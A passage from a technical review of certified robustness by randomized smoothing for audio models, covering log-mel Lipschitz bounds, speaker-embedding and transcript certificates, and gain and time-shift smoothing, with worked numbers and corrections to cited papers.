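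Lecuyer and colleagues had a similar problem with images. Their CIFAR and house-number classifiers standardised each image before labelling it, which made the effect of a small change depend on the image. They removed that step, and their networks' ordinary accuracy rose on all three data sets.

### From a feature radius to a waveform radius

A feature certificate can become a waveform certificate if the front end cannot magnify changes by more than a known factor. A Lipschitz constant L of ψ is a number for which

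‖ψ(x) − ψ(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′.

If x′ is within R_z/L of x, its table is within R_z of the original table, and the vote gives the same label. The waveform radius is therefore

R = R_z / L.

Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, prove this for image networks. They mistakenly assign L to the second half of the network in the printed theorem, but correctly assign it to the first half in the proof. They built the first half from layers that preserve distances, so that L = 1, and added the noise after it. Certification time fell from about 12 to 8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image because only the second half had to process each noisy copy, but accuracy also fell somewhat.

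Rescaling the features does not change the waveform radius R. Multiplying every feature by ten also multiplies L by ten, and a network that tolerated noise of 0.02 now tolerates 0.2, so the two changes cancel. A feature radius therefore cannot be converted to a waveform radius until L is known.

For a linear step, L is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the step can stretch any vector. Ideal resampling from 48 to 16 kHz has L = 1/√3, because a third as many samples represent the same sound. A radius certified at 16 kHz is therefore 1.73 times as large for the original 48 kHz recording, although the SNR stays the same. The projections that Pfrommer and colleagues apply before adding noise have L = 1.

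Non-linear steps are harder to bound. Lecuyer and colleagues multiply the constants of successive steps, find that the resulting bound becomes increasingly loose, and recommend adding noise early. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) does this for transformers, adding noise directly after the first linear layer because the attention layers have no simple bound that the designer can enforce.

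In audio systems, the steps that are hard to certify come early, in the front end. *LipsAM* (2026) notes that systems which modify a spectrogram's amplitudes are generally not Lipschitz, even when the network inside them is, and proposes two designs that are Lipschitz.

### Why the logarithm magnifies changes near silence

The first steps of the log-mel computation, which cut a clip into frames, apply the window and take the Fourier transform, are linear. If together they multiply the energy of a change by at most B, their Lipschitz constant is L = √B. Keeping only the magnitude of each frequency does not increase this constant, and *Invertibility and Robustness of Phaseless Reconstruction* (2013) proves that √B is the smallest constant that works for the magnitudes.

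Let u be the magnitude of one frequency. The rest of the front end computes log(u²), whose slope is 2/u. The slope is 2 at u = 1 and 2,000 at u = 0.001, and it grows without bound as u approaches zero. Without a floor, the front end therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant L, and R_z/L is zero for any feature radius R_z.

Programs need a floor anyway, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If they add a constant c to the energy, the slope becomes

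2u / (u² + c),

which is largest at u = √c, where it equals 1/√c. Replacing energies below c by c, as many programs do, gives a maximum slope of 2/√c.

Real mel bands combine several frequencies. The square root of a band's energy is a weighted L2 norm of the magnitudes, so it cannot change by more than the weighted norm of their changes. If the overlapping triangular weights add up to at most 1 at every frequency, the added floor gives the whole table

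L ≤ √(B/c).

Bounding the slopes of the square and the logarithm separately, then multiplying the two maxima, would give a far worse bound. The square is steepest for loud sounds and the logarithm for quiet ones, so no sound reaches both maxima.

The frame settings of Park and colleagues allow a worked example. With an unscaled 1,024-point transform and a Hann window, a common bell shape, B is about 520. The average cell energy for a clip at RMS level 1 is about 1,200. At σ = 0.02 with 10,000 copies, the largest possible feature radius is 0.064, and the floor determines how much of it survives:

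| Floor | L at most | Waveform radius | Certified SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB below the average cell | 6.6 | 0.0097 | 82 dB |
| 40 dB below | 66 | 0.00097 | 102 dB |
| 80 dB below | 6,600 | 0.0000097 | 142 dB |
| c = 10⁻¹⁰ (131 dB below) | 2.3 million | 0.000000028 | 193 dB |

Adding noise of σ = 0.02 to the waveform gave a radius of 0.064, or 66 dB. The radius in the last row is useless in practice because it is less than half the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1.

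The conversion depends only on the largest slope near the recording in question, so the steep slope matters most when a recording contains silence. Short clips often end in silence because the program pads them with zeros to reach a standard length. A tone with an amplitude of 0.00003, added to 400 of those zeros, has an L2 norm of 0.0004, about 1/150 of the waveform radius. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, it raises one cell of the table by about 11, which is 180 times the feature radius.

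Waveform smoothing avoids this problem even though the classifier still contains the logarithm. Smoothing adds noise to the silent passages of every copy, so the classifier never takes the logarithm of an energy near 10⁻¹⁰. At σ = 0.0025, the noise alone gives an average cell energy of about 0.0075, much more than the faint tone's.

### Choosing a floor

A high floor makes the conversion useful but hides quiet sounds, and some consonants are much quieter than vowels. A tester could also add more noise to the table. With a floor 40 dB below the average cell, feature noise of 1.3 would match the waveform certificate at σ = 0.02, and would typically change a cell's energy by a factor of 3.7. With a floor 20 dB below, noise of 0.13 would be enough. Most networks could probably handle that, but the table would contain much less detail. Park and colleagues tested neither combination.

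The usual software defaults are unsuitable for this purpose. librosa, a Python library for audio analysis, raises energies below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value, then raises any cell more than 80 dB below the clip's loudest cell to exactly 80 dB below it. The second floor is usually much higher, which lowers the steepest slope, but it depends on the recording, so L does too.

*Trainable Frontend For Robust and Far-Field Keyword Spotting* (2016) plots a log-mel table with an added offset of 0.1. In the units of the example above, that offset would be 41 dB below the average cell. Another program may scale its energies differently, which could make the same 0.1 a very high or very low floor.

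The same paper proposes replacing the logarithm with per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN). PCEN divides each band's energy by a power of the sum of its recent running average and a small constant, then applies a root. *Parameterized Channel Normalization for Far-field Deep Speaker Verification* (2021) says PCEN removes the logarithm's singularity at zero. PCEN's slope is finite but can still be steep. *EdgeSpot* (2026), a keyword spotter, uses PCEN with the small constant set to 10⁻⁶. With the other settings from the 2016 paper's plot, the steepest slope for a sound that starts after silence is about 600 per unit of magnitude, compared with 1,000 for a logarithm with an added floor of 10⁻⁶. A change in one frame also affects later frames through the running average, so the Lipschitz constant for the whole table may be larger.

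White-box verifiers do not need a single constant for the front end, because they bound each square and logarithm for the specific recording. The logarithm is also a problem here, because an ordinary linear lower bound on a square can fall below zero, where the logarithm is undefined. Ryou and colleagues use a threshold of 10⁻⁵ to prevent this. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) also includes the square and the logarithm in the verification.

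### What a report has to state

Park and colleagues recommend that testers choose the threat model first and then place the noise so that the certified set matches it. If the threat is a change to the sound that reaches a device, the noise belongs on the waveform. A feature certificate suits tests of how stable the network is when the table itself varies. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), which includes an experiment on audio volume, applies noise before the spectral conversion and treats 16-bit rounding as a separate source of error.

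Their reporting rules ask for the certified vector, the perturbation, any later processing and the scale of the result. For their own keyword experiment at σ = 0.02, a complete entry would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Certified vector | mono waveform, 16 kHz, one second, 16,000 samples |
| Gain policy | RMS level 1 (inferred from the SNRs), computed from the clean clip and held fixed |
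| Noise and sampling | Gaussian, σ = 0.02, 10,000 copies, α = 0.001 |
| Radius | median 0.063972 in L2 norm |
| Certified SNR | median 65.92 dB |
| Processing between noise and classifier | none |

The level matters most when readers compare papers. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which deals with speaker recognition, trains with σ between 0 and 0.3 on waveforms that range from −1 to 1. The upper value is 15 times the largest σ of Park and colleagues, but relative to the signal it is 150 times as large for a recording with a level of 0.1. For the same recording, the ratio for AudioPure's σ of 0.5 rises from 25 to 250.

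A feature certificate also needs to state the type of logarithm, the scaling of the transform and the floor. It should not give a waveform SNR unless the tester has a valid L. With peak normalisation, readers also need to know whether the device recomputes the gain, because recomputing it can shrink the radius by a factor of 15 or more.

The entry for later processing should include number formats. Voráček and Hein showed that rounding after the noise is added can invalidate a certificate, and coarse formats can also remove much of the noise. Park and colleagues trained their networks partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, three times the smallest σ they used. Their fixed-gain ratio of 1.000 indicates that the noisy waveform kept its precision, but storing it in bfloat16 would round away most of the noise on the loudest samples.

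## Speaker embeddings and transcripts

The certificates described so far rely on counting votes for labels from a fixed list. Many speaker-recognition systems instead return a vector, so that their owners can add new users without retraining the network, and transcription systems return whole sentences. To certify either kind of output, a tester first has to convert it to a form that the smoothing theorem covers.

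### Averaging embeddings instead of counting votes

A speaker network f turns a recording into an embedding, a vector of length 1 with a few hundred coordinates. Training places embeddings of the same voice close together. To enrol a speaker, the system averages the embeddings of a few of their recordings and rescales the average to length 1 to get a reference vector. It then identifies the speaker of a new recording by finding the reference vector nearest to the recording's embedding.

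Korzh and colleagues smooth the embedding itself:

g(x) = the average of f(x + ε) over the noise ε.

Let c₁ be the reference nearest to g(x) and c₂ the second nearest. The method projects g(x) on the difference between them and rescales the result:

φ = ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖₂) + 1/2,

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. Since every embedding has length 1, φ lies between 0 and 1, and it exceeds 1/2 when g(x) is closer to c₁ than to c₂. The certified radius is

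R = σ · Φ⁻¹(φ).

This is the one-sided formula with φ in place of the vote share. Each noisy copy contributes a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or a no. The Lipschitz argument that Sun and colleagues used for vote shares also holds for averages of these numbers. A change of length ‖δ‖₂ therefore moves Φ⁻¹(φ) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, so φ stays above 1/2 for any change shorter than R.

Partial votes make the radius much smaller. Suppose that every noisy copy has exactly the embedding c₁. A vote would be unanimous, and 100,000 copies would certify 3.81σ. But φ also depends on the angle between the two references, and more sampling can't change that:

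| Cosine between c₁ and c₂ | φ | Radius | Radius by the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right angle) | 0.854 | 1.05σ | 0.89σ |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67σ | 0.63σ |
| 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.39σ | 0.38σ |

The last column follows *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* by Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), who worked with images. Few-shot learning means recognising a class from a handful of examples, as a speaker system does after enrolment. They prove that g moves by at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, for each unit of change in the input. The radius is the distance from g(x) to the boundary between c₁ and c₂, divided by this rate. The two methods agree when g(x) is close to the boundary, and the newer one gives an increasingly larger radius than the other as the distance grows.

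Both papers misprint the older radius by squaring ‖c₁ − c₂‖₂ in the denominator of the boundary distance. The table uses the correct formula, without the square. If the experiments used the printed formula, they made the older method look worse than it is wherever the two references were more than 1 apart (a cosine below 0.5).

### Confidence intervals for a thousand speakers

Nobody can compute g(x) exactly, so the program has to estimate φ and also find out which two references are nearest. The squared distance from an averaged embedding to a reference is on average too large, because the sampling error adds to it. Pautov and colleagues avoid this with two independent averages, ĝ₁ and ĝ₂, each from N noisy copies. The dot product

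⟨ĝ₁ − cᵢ, ĝ₂ − cᵢ⟩

has exactly ‖g(x) − cᵢ‖₂² as its expected value, because independent errors cancel on average.

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent numbers each lie in a range of width w, their average differs from its expected value by t or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nt²/w²). The inequality works for any bounded numbers, whereas Clopper–Pearson needs yes-or-no counts. Korzh and colleagues compute such an interval for the distance to every reference. If the intervals are enough to identify the nearest and second-nearest references, the program lowers its estimate of φ by √(ln(2/α)/(4N)) and reports the radius. Otherwise it tries again with more copies, and it abstains when it reaches the maximum. With 100,000 copies in total and α = 0.001, the estimate drops by only 0.006.

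The failure probability is a bigger problem. One wrong interval can spoil the choice of the two references, so with K speakers Korzh and colleagues put the chance of an error at

1 − (1 − α)^(K+1).

At the default settings, α = 0.001 and K = 1,118, this comes to 67%. For the largest enrolment tested, more than 7,300 speakers, it exceeds 99.9%. The formula also treats the intervals as independent, although they share the same noisy copies, and it leaves out the added chance of failure when the program retries. The real rate of false certificates is probably far lower, since Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and an error about a distant speaker does no harm, but the stated guarantee is very weak. Dividing α by the 1,119 intervals would fix the guarantee for a single round, and would raise the reduction in φ only from 0.006 to 0.009.

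### A third speaker can be the real danger

The theorem uses only the two nearest references, so with three or more speakers the radius can be too large. The following counterexample is not in the paper. Let c₁ and c₂ have a cosine similarity of 0.82, and let c₃ be orthogonal to both. The network returns c₁ on one side of a flat boundary and c₃ on the other, and 55% of the noisy copies fall on the c₁ side. The averaged embedding is then 0.55c₁ + 0.45c₃, and its dot products with c₁, c₂ and c₃ are 0.55, 0.451 and 0.45.

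So c₂ narrowly comes second, φ is 0.5825, and the theorem gives a radius of 0.208σ. But a change of 0.126σ towards the boundary with c₃ puts half of the copies on the other side, and any larger change in that direction makes c₃ the answer. The second-nearest reference may not have the nearest decision boundary, because the distance to the boundary also depends on how far that reference is from c₁.

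The repair is to compute φ against every rival and use the smallest value, which gives 0.089σ here. This takes no extra queries, because the same noisy copies can be used for every rival. It would also remove an unnecessary reason to abstain. The published program abstains when it cannot distinguish the second-nearest reference from the third, and with a thousand speakers those two may be almost equally close even when the first is much closer. It is unclear how much the repair would shrink the published radii.

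### Results on celebrity voices

Korzh and colleagues tested on recordings of 118 speakers from VoxCeleb1 and VoxCeleb2, collections of celebrity speech from YouTube. The default setup had 1,118 enrolled speakers with five recordings each, three-second clips sampled at 16 kHz, and σ = 0.01. Without noise, ECAPA-TDNN, which takes a mel spectrogram, was 95.0% accurate, and a network from the Pyannote toolkit, which takes the raw waveform, was 88.3% accurate. Averaging over noise raised the equal error rate slightly, from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for the Pyannote network.

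The radii were small. At σ = 0.01, the plots of certified accuracy end at radii between 0.003 and 0.006. For a clip with a root-mean-square level of 0.1, a radius of 0.004 corresponds to an SNR of 75 dB. Larger σ gave larger radii but lower accuracy. Using more noisy copies improved the results, and enrolling more speakers worsened them. Changing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 made little difference, as expected, since the bound depends on its logarithm.

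Ordinary voting among the enrolled speakers did about ten times better. Its plots in the 2024 preprint extend to about 0.04, close to the ceiling of 0.038 for 100,000 unanimous votes. Korzh and colleagues argue that their method suits embedding networks because it does not need class probabilities. Voting does not need them either, since each noisy copy can vote for its nearest reference. Voting also requires only the speaker's name from the system under test, not the embedding. Both an averaged embedding and the two-sided voting formula can give a certificate when no speaker wins half of the votes.

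In the preprint, Korzh and colleagues write that their method "significantly outperforms" the older one, but in the later conference version they call the improvement marginal, perhaps because the gain in the table above is only a few per cent unless the references are far apart. The preprint also covers more networks. A certificate took about 30 seconds for Pyannote and 120 for ECAPA-TDNN, but about 4,300 for networks from the Wespeaker toolkit, which could not process copies in batches. For two of the Wespeaker networks, with at most 5,000 copies per clip, certified accuracy stayed below roughly 20% for one and 30% for the other.

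The preprint also describes its certificates as "loose". Under a gradient attack, accuracy remained far above the certified figures, although the preprint notes that stronger attacks might close part of this gap. Part of the gap comes from the method, because even a network that returned c₁ for every input would get a certificate of only about σ when the references are at right angles. Extra training on noise did not help ECAPA-TDNN, which had already been trained on noisy speech.

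*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reported smoothing radii for 1,172 speakers, although Korzh and colleagues later believed that nobody had published provable robustness for speaker recognition before. The 2019 radii apply to changes in processed features, not in the waveform. Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues avoided matching against references because such a system returns a label without a probability. They could have used one, because counting labels over noisy copies gives the probability.

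Their system first decides whether the speaker is a man or a woman and then considers only speakers of that sex. For women at σ = 0.025, this raised the mean radius from 0.123 to 0.255. But 0.255 is more than 10σ, and certifying 10σ by voting would take over 10²³ unanimous votes. These radii probably come from the network's rescaled scores, so they are not comparable with radii from counted votes.

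### Verifying a claimed identity

In speaker verification, such as when a bank checks a caller's identity, the system compares the caller's embedding with one stored reference and accepts the caller if the similarity exceeds a threshold. There is no second reference to use as c₂, so φ is undefined, and Korzh and colleagues state that their method cannot certify verification.

Smoothing itself still works. With the reference and the threshold fixed, the system is a classifier with two labels, "accept" and "reject". Each noisy copy of the call can vote, and the standard formula gives a radius. A tester who prefers to average can use the number (⟨f(x + ε), c⟩ + 1)/2, where c is the stored reference. If p is its average and τ the threshold on the same scale, the decision holds for every change smaller than

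σ · |Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)|.

An average similarity of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3 give p = 0.8 and τ = 0.65, so the radius is 0.46σ. These certificates assume that the enrolment recording is unaltered. If an attacker could change both recordings, the tester would have to add noise to both, and the radius would limit the combined size of the two changes.

### Smoothing speakers without a certificate

Most work on noise as a defence for speaker recognition measures accuracy under attack without proving robustness. For example, *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, by Joshi and colleagues, uses a single noisy copy of the input for each decision, because more copies brought no improvement. A certified radius is calculated from the share of noisy copies that vote for the same class, so one copy is not enough to calculate it.

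Smoothing worked well as an empirical defence in a test of identifying 40 speakers from 1,283 recordings. An iterative gradient attack that could change each audio sample by up to 0.01 cut the undefended network's accuracy from 100% to 0%. With noise of σ = 0.2 and a network retrained on noisy speech, accuracy under the same attack was 97.7%. As a rule of thumb in these experiments, σ had to be about ten times the attack's limit per sample. To certify a five-second clip, σ must be 88 times the limit, even with 10,000 unanimous votes.

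The same experiments show how much measured accuracy can depend on the attack. Another defence rebuilt the waveform from its log-mel table with a neural vocoder. Its accuracy was 99.5% when the attacker only approximated the vocoder's gradients, and 0.8% when the attacker computed them exactly. Adding noise before the vocoder raised accuracy under the exact-gradient attack to 86.7%, still lower than with noise alone.

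### Voting on transcripts

A transcriber can produce so many different sentences that counting identical answers is useless. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable models and noise 15 dB below the speech.

Olivier and Raj therefore vote on words, using ROVER, which the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the output of several recognisers. ROVER starts with one transcript and aligns the others with it one at a time, choosing the alignment with the fewest substituted, inserted and deleted words and using the time at which each word occurs. It then picks the most frequent word, or silence, at each position. Its running time grows faster than the number of transcripts, and using more than 50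 is impractical, so Olivier and Raj mostly used 16.

The table gives word error rates for the DeepSpeech2 network on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The word error rate is the number of substituted, inserted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Without noise, DeepSpeech2 had an error rate of 9.7%.

| DeepSpeech2 with noise added | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
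|---|---|---|
| One noisy copy, no vote | 27% | 63% |
| Most frequent transcript of 100 | 27% | 69% |
| ROVER on 16 transcripts | 20% | 50% |
| Noise training, no vote | 11% | 16% |
| Noise training and ROVER on 16 | 9% | 12% |

Training on noise helps far more than voting does. For a transcriber that can't be retrained, Olivier and Raj put a standard noise-reduction filter in front, which gave 14% and 26% when combined with ROVER. They print the noise levels as 0.1 and 0.2 at one point, but the SNR of 10 to 14 dB they report for the weaker noise is much more plausible for 0.01.

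They then attacked the first 100 test recordings with gradients averaged over 16 noisy copies. An untargeted attack at an SNR of 25 dB raised the undefended network's error rate to 100%. With noise training, σ = 0.02 and ROVER, the rate was 60%. ROVER's vote contributed little, since the rate was 64% without it.

Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, which has no limit on the size of the change to the audio, still made the defended network produce nearly the sentence that the attacker wanted. But the change had to be about nine times larger, at an SNR of 8 dB instead of 27 dB, which made it clearly audible.

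### A certificate for the word error rate

Olivier and Raj obtain a certificate, which none of these measurements provides, by reducing transcription to a yes-or-no question. The tester fixes a sentence s, such as the transcript that ROVER produced, and an error limit k. The answer for each noisy copy is yes if the word error rate of its transcript against s is below k. This makes a classifier with two labels, so the usual theorem applies. If the answer is yes with probability p > 1/2, it remains yes more than half of the time for every change to the audio smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

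Suppose k = 0.2, σ = 0.01, and at least 90% of the noisy transcripts differ from s by less than 20%. After any change to the audio with an L2 norm below 0.0128, more than half of the noisy transcripts will still be that close to s.

This guarantee covers individual noisy transcripts, not the sentence that ROVER would assemble from them after an attack. Suppose that just over half of the transcripts are close to s and all the others contain the attacker's sentence. If a few of the close transcripts have an error that matches the attacker's word at some position, that word wins the vote there. An error limit also treats all words alike, so a 10% limit on a twenty-word sentence still allows the word "not" to be lost. Olivier and Raj suggest that center smoothing, a general method for outputs with a distance between them, might give a tighter bound, but they leave this open.

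They publish no certified radii because they considered it infeasible to generate tens of thousands of transcripts per recording with their large model on one graphics card. The radii would also have been far too small to cover the attacks they tested. For a ten-second recording at their weaker noise level, 10,000 unanimous answers would certify robustness to changes at an SNR of about 54 dB. The targeted attack on the noise-trained system needed a change about 100 times as large, at 14 dB.

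The same reduction works for any yes-or-no question about a transcript. For a voice assistant, it might be more useful to certify whether the transcript contains a command to unlock the door than to certify the error rate. If the assistant acts on the majority answer over noisy copies of the audio, the certificate covers the decision whether to unlock the door, even if other words in the transcript change.

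## Gain, filtering, echo and other changes that are not small additions

Turning a recording up by one decibel is barely audible, but it changes every sample by 12%. For the one-second example clip with a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.1, that change has an L2 norm of 1.54. Relative to the recording, this is about 240 times the largest median radius in the keyword experiments of Park and colleagues. Other everyday changes are also far too large for such a certificate:

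| Change to the clip | L2 norm | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Volume up by 1 dB | 1.54 | 18.3 dB |
| Volume doubled (6 dB) | 12.65 | 0 dB |
| Delay of one sample, 200 Hz tone | 0.99 | 22.1 dB |
| Delay of one sample, 1 kHz tone | 4.94 | 8.2 dB |
| Delay of one sample, 4 kHz tone | 17.9 | −3.0 dB |
| One echo, 20 dB quieter than the sound | 1.27 | 20 dB |

At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, one sample lasts 62.5 microseconds, in which sound travels about 2 cm. Listeners don't notice a delay of one sample, but it changes high tones a lot because their neighbouring samples differ greatly. Ignoring the ends of the clip, the delay changes a tone of frequency f by 2 · sin(πf/16,000) times its norm. At 4 kHz, the norm of the change is about 1.4 times that of the tone.

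The L2 norm of an echo depends on how loud it is, not on when it arrives. Listeners hear an echo after 2 milliseconds as a slight change in tone and one after 200 milliseconds as a repeat, but if the two are equally loud, they have the same norm.

Some classifiers are designed to be unaffected by some of these changes. For example, if a device rescales every recording to a fixed RMS level, a volume change has no effect unless it causes clipping or noticeable rounding. But *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) found that pitch shifting, time stretching and echo can severely impair detectors of synthetic speech while barely affecting perceived quality.

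### Putting the noise on the volume control

A volume change has a single setting, the gain, and a delay has a single setting too. A tester can therefore draw that one setting at random instead of adding noise to 16,000 samples. Let ψ_β(x) be the recording x after a transformation with setting β. The smoothed classifier becomes

g(x) = the label c for which Pr[f(ψ_β(x)) = c] is largest,

where β is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev prove that g(ψ_γ(x)) = g(x) for every setting γ with

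|γ| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

provided that the transformation meets the composition condition

ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_(β+γ)(x) for all β and γ.

The formula is the same as for additive noise, but the radius is now in units of the setting, such as decibels or milliseconds.

The condition is needed because the tester applies a random β to a recording that the attacker has already altered with γ. If applying γ and then β is the same as applying γ + β, the altered recording produces the same family of copies as the original, with the Gaussian shifted by γ. The half-space argument then works along the single axis of the setting. Otherwise, the two families can contain different recordings, and votes on one may give no information about votes on the other.

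Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) loosen this condition in *TSS*. Applying a transformation twice must still equal applying it once with some other setting, but the two settings need not add. For a fixed first setting, the combined setting must be a smooth, one-to-one function of the second. They call such transformations resolvable.

Gain meets the stricter condition if the tester measures it on a logarithmic scale. With ψ_β(x) = e^β · x, a gain of γ followed by a gain of β is a gain of β + γ. Suppose that σ = 0.3, which is 2.6 dB, and that pA = 0.99. The one-sided radius is

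0.3 × 2.33 = 0.70,

and e^0.70 is about 2. The answer is therefore certified for every volume from half to double the original, or about ±6 dB. In practice, 9,900 votes out of 10,000 certify 5.8 dB, and a unanimous vote certifies 8.3 dB.

Each copy needs one random number whatever the recording's length, so this calculation has no penalty of 10 · log₁₀(d). The ordinary waveform certificate for keywords at σ = 0.02 covers a volume change of only 0.004 dB.

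The gain certificate covers only the recordings that differ from x by a volume change, which form a single line in a space of 16,000 dimensions. An attacker who turns the volume up by 1 dB and also adds a faint disturbance leaves that line. Li, Rimanic and colleagues can certify such mixtures, but for fewer inputs. On CIFAR-10, they certified 70.2% of images against rotations of up to 10° combined with brightness changes of up to 10%. When they also allowed a disturbance with an L2 norm of up to 0.05, the figure fell to 64.2%.

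### The volume test on spoken commands

Fischer and colleagues tested gain smoothing on Speech Commands, with 30 words and clips of one second. Their classifier was an image network that reads a compressed version of the log-mel table. It labelled 93 of 100 test clips correctly without smoothing. With σ = 3 dB, the smoothed classifier had these certified accuracies:

| Volume change covered | Certified accuracy |
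|---|---|
| ±1 dB | 92% |
| ±2 dB | 89% |
| ±3 dB | 83% |
| ±4 dB | 69% |

The paper says these radii correspond to "±1.12, ±1.26, ±1.41 and ±1.58 dB", but those numbers are the amplitude factors for 1, 2, 3 and 4 dB.

Two gain changes combine exactly into one only in exact arithmetic. If an attacker stores the louder recording in a 16-bit file, rounding changes every sample slightly, and the copies the tester makes from it no longer match copies made from the original. Fischer and colleagues handle this by smoothing twice. They draw a random gain, then add Gaussian noise to the result and take a vote over the noisy copies. This inner vote has an ordinary L2 certificate, which must cover the rounding error. The error had a norm of at most 0.005 for about three quarters of the recordings, and waveform smoothing can certify a radius that small.

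Each clip needed 60,000 labels, from 400 noisy copies at each of 150 random gains, and took about 27 seconds. With only 150 gains, even a unanimous vote certifies just 4.1 dB at the failure level used, after subtracting five percentage points from the vote share for possible rounding failures. By this calculation, every clip certified at 4 dB needed a unanimous vote, so some of the decline from 83% to 69% may come from the small number of gains. The bound on the rounding error also assumes a volume change of at most 3 dB, so the experiment did not establish the last row of the table.

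Clipping is harder to deal with than rounding. In a second test with smaller volume changes, the rounding error stayed below 0.0055 for 92 of 100 altered recordings. For the other eight, the error was much larger because the gain had pushed many samples beyond the 16-bit range. Lowering the volume afterwards does not restore the clipped peaks.

The proof still holds if the tester's own copies clip after the random gain, because that clipping counts as part of the base classifier. But clipping in the attacker's recording breaks the composition condition the proof relies on. A certificate for the example clip, whose loudest sample is at 0.5, can therefore cover increases of at most 6 dB, however clear the vote is.

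### Uneven noise and combined changes

The certified range does not have to be symmetric. Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, draw the multiplier itself from a Rayleigh distribution, which takes only positive values and has a long upper tail. They set its median to 1, and their certified range runs from

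√(ln pA / ln ½) to √(ln(1 − pA) / ln ½).

They mention audio volume as an example of a multiplicative setting, but they tested only images, mainly with gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power. If the multiplier were a gain and pA were 0.99, the range would be 0.12 to 2.58, or −18.4 to +8.2 dB. The wider range for decreases would suit audio, since clipping limits increases anyway.

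The range is so wide mainly because the noise is so strong. On a decibel scale, this Rayleigh noise has a standard deviation of 5.6 dB. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would certify ±13 dB, about the same total width. With either noise, the classifier has to give the same answer on 99% of the copies, including some very quiet ones.

Muravev and Petiushko also tested their smoothed classifier against gamma correction and found it hardly more robust than the same network without smoothing. The robustness came from training on altered images, and smoothing made it possible to certify. Accuracy dropped significantly when they allowed for rounding to eight bits per colour, because they then needed the same two layers of smoothing as Fischer and colleagues.

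*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certifies combinations of resolvable transformations. Its method calculates how quickly a label's vote share can change as the transformation's settings change, and adds this up along a path from the original settings to the altered ones. For additive Gaussian noise, this gives the standard formula. In other cases, the method estimates the necessary functions numerically, and the stated failure probability accounts for errors in the vote count but not in those estimates.

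The image counterpart of gain is contrast, which multiplies every pixel by a factor. On ImageNet, with the logarithm of the factor drawn at a noise setting of 0.3, 68% of images were certified for factors between 0.6 and 1.4, equivalent to an audio gain of −4.4 to +2.9 dB. Only 9% were certified for contrast factors between 0.8 and 1.2 combined with shifts of up to 25 pixels. Korzh and colleagues attribute such low rates to excessive smoothing, which often leaves the right label with less than half of the votes. A combined certificate for gain and delay could have the same problem, though an audio classifier trained on both might do better.

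### Which audio changes compose

The table lists the certification status of each change and the type of data on which the smoothing papers discussed here tested a certificate for it. Some entries are for the closest image transformation, such as scaling in place of time stretching.

| Change | Does it compose? | Main obstacle | Certificate tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | yes, decibels add | clipping, rounding | speech, images |
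| Time shift | only if no samples are lost | zeros replace lost samples | images |
| Low-pass filtering | for some filter shapes | real filters have other shapes | images (blur) |
| Time stretching | no | interpolation, overlapping frames | images (scaling) |
| Pitch shifting | no | same as for stretching | none |
| Room echo | whole room responses do, single echoes don't | thousands of settings | none |

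**Time shift.** Programs usually shift a clip without changing its length. They fill the gap with zeros and drop the samples pushed off the end, as *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* (2026) describes. Shifting a clip to the right and then back therefore loses its last samples, so the composition condition fails.

Shifts of a clip compose if the samples that leave at one end return at the other. They also compose if the tester cuts the clip from a longer recording and shifts the position of the cut. For a device that listens continuously, a random shift with a standard deviation of 50 ms and pA = 0.99 would certify delays of up to 116 ms. Li, Rimanic and colleagues say that shifts of an image also compose if the program fills the gap with a mirror image of the content, but taken literally this is wrong. A clip with samples a, b, c,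 d becomes a, a, b, c when shifted by one sample, and shifting it back gives a, b, c, c.

A tester can check delays by whole samples without smoothing by trying every shift. At 16 kHz, there are only 3,201 shifts of up to 100 ms in either direction, so this takes fewer than a third of the queries of an ordinary smoothing certificate. The result is certain and applies to the base classifier itself, even if the program fills the gaps with zeros. Li, Rimanic and colleagues mention this approach for images. It does not cover delays by a fraction of a sample.

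**Low-pass filtering.** A Gaussian filter reduces the strength of each frequency ω, in radians per sample, by a factor of exp(−αω²/2). Two such filters in a row multiply these factors, so their settings α add up. Since a filter can only remove detail, α is never negative, and Li, Rimanic and colleagues draw it from an exponential distribution. If the mean of that distribution is m, the same argument about the worst possible classifier gives a certificate for every

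α < m · ln(1 / (2(1 − pA))),

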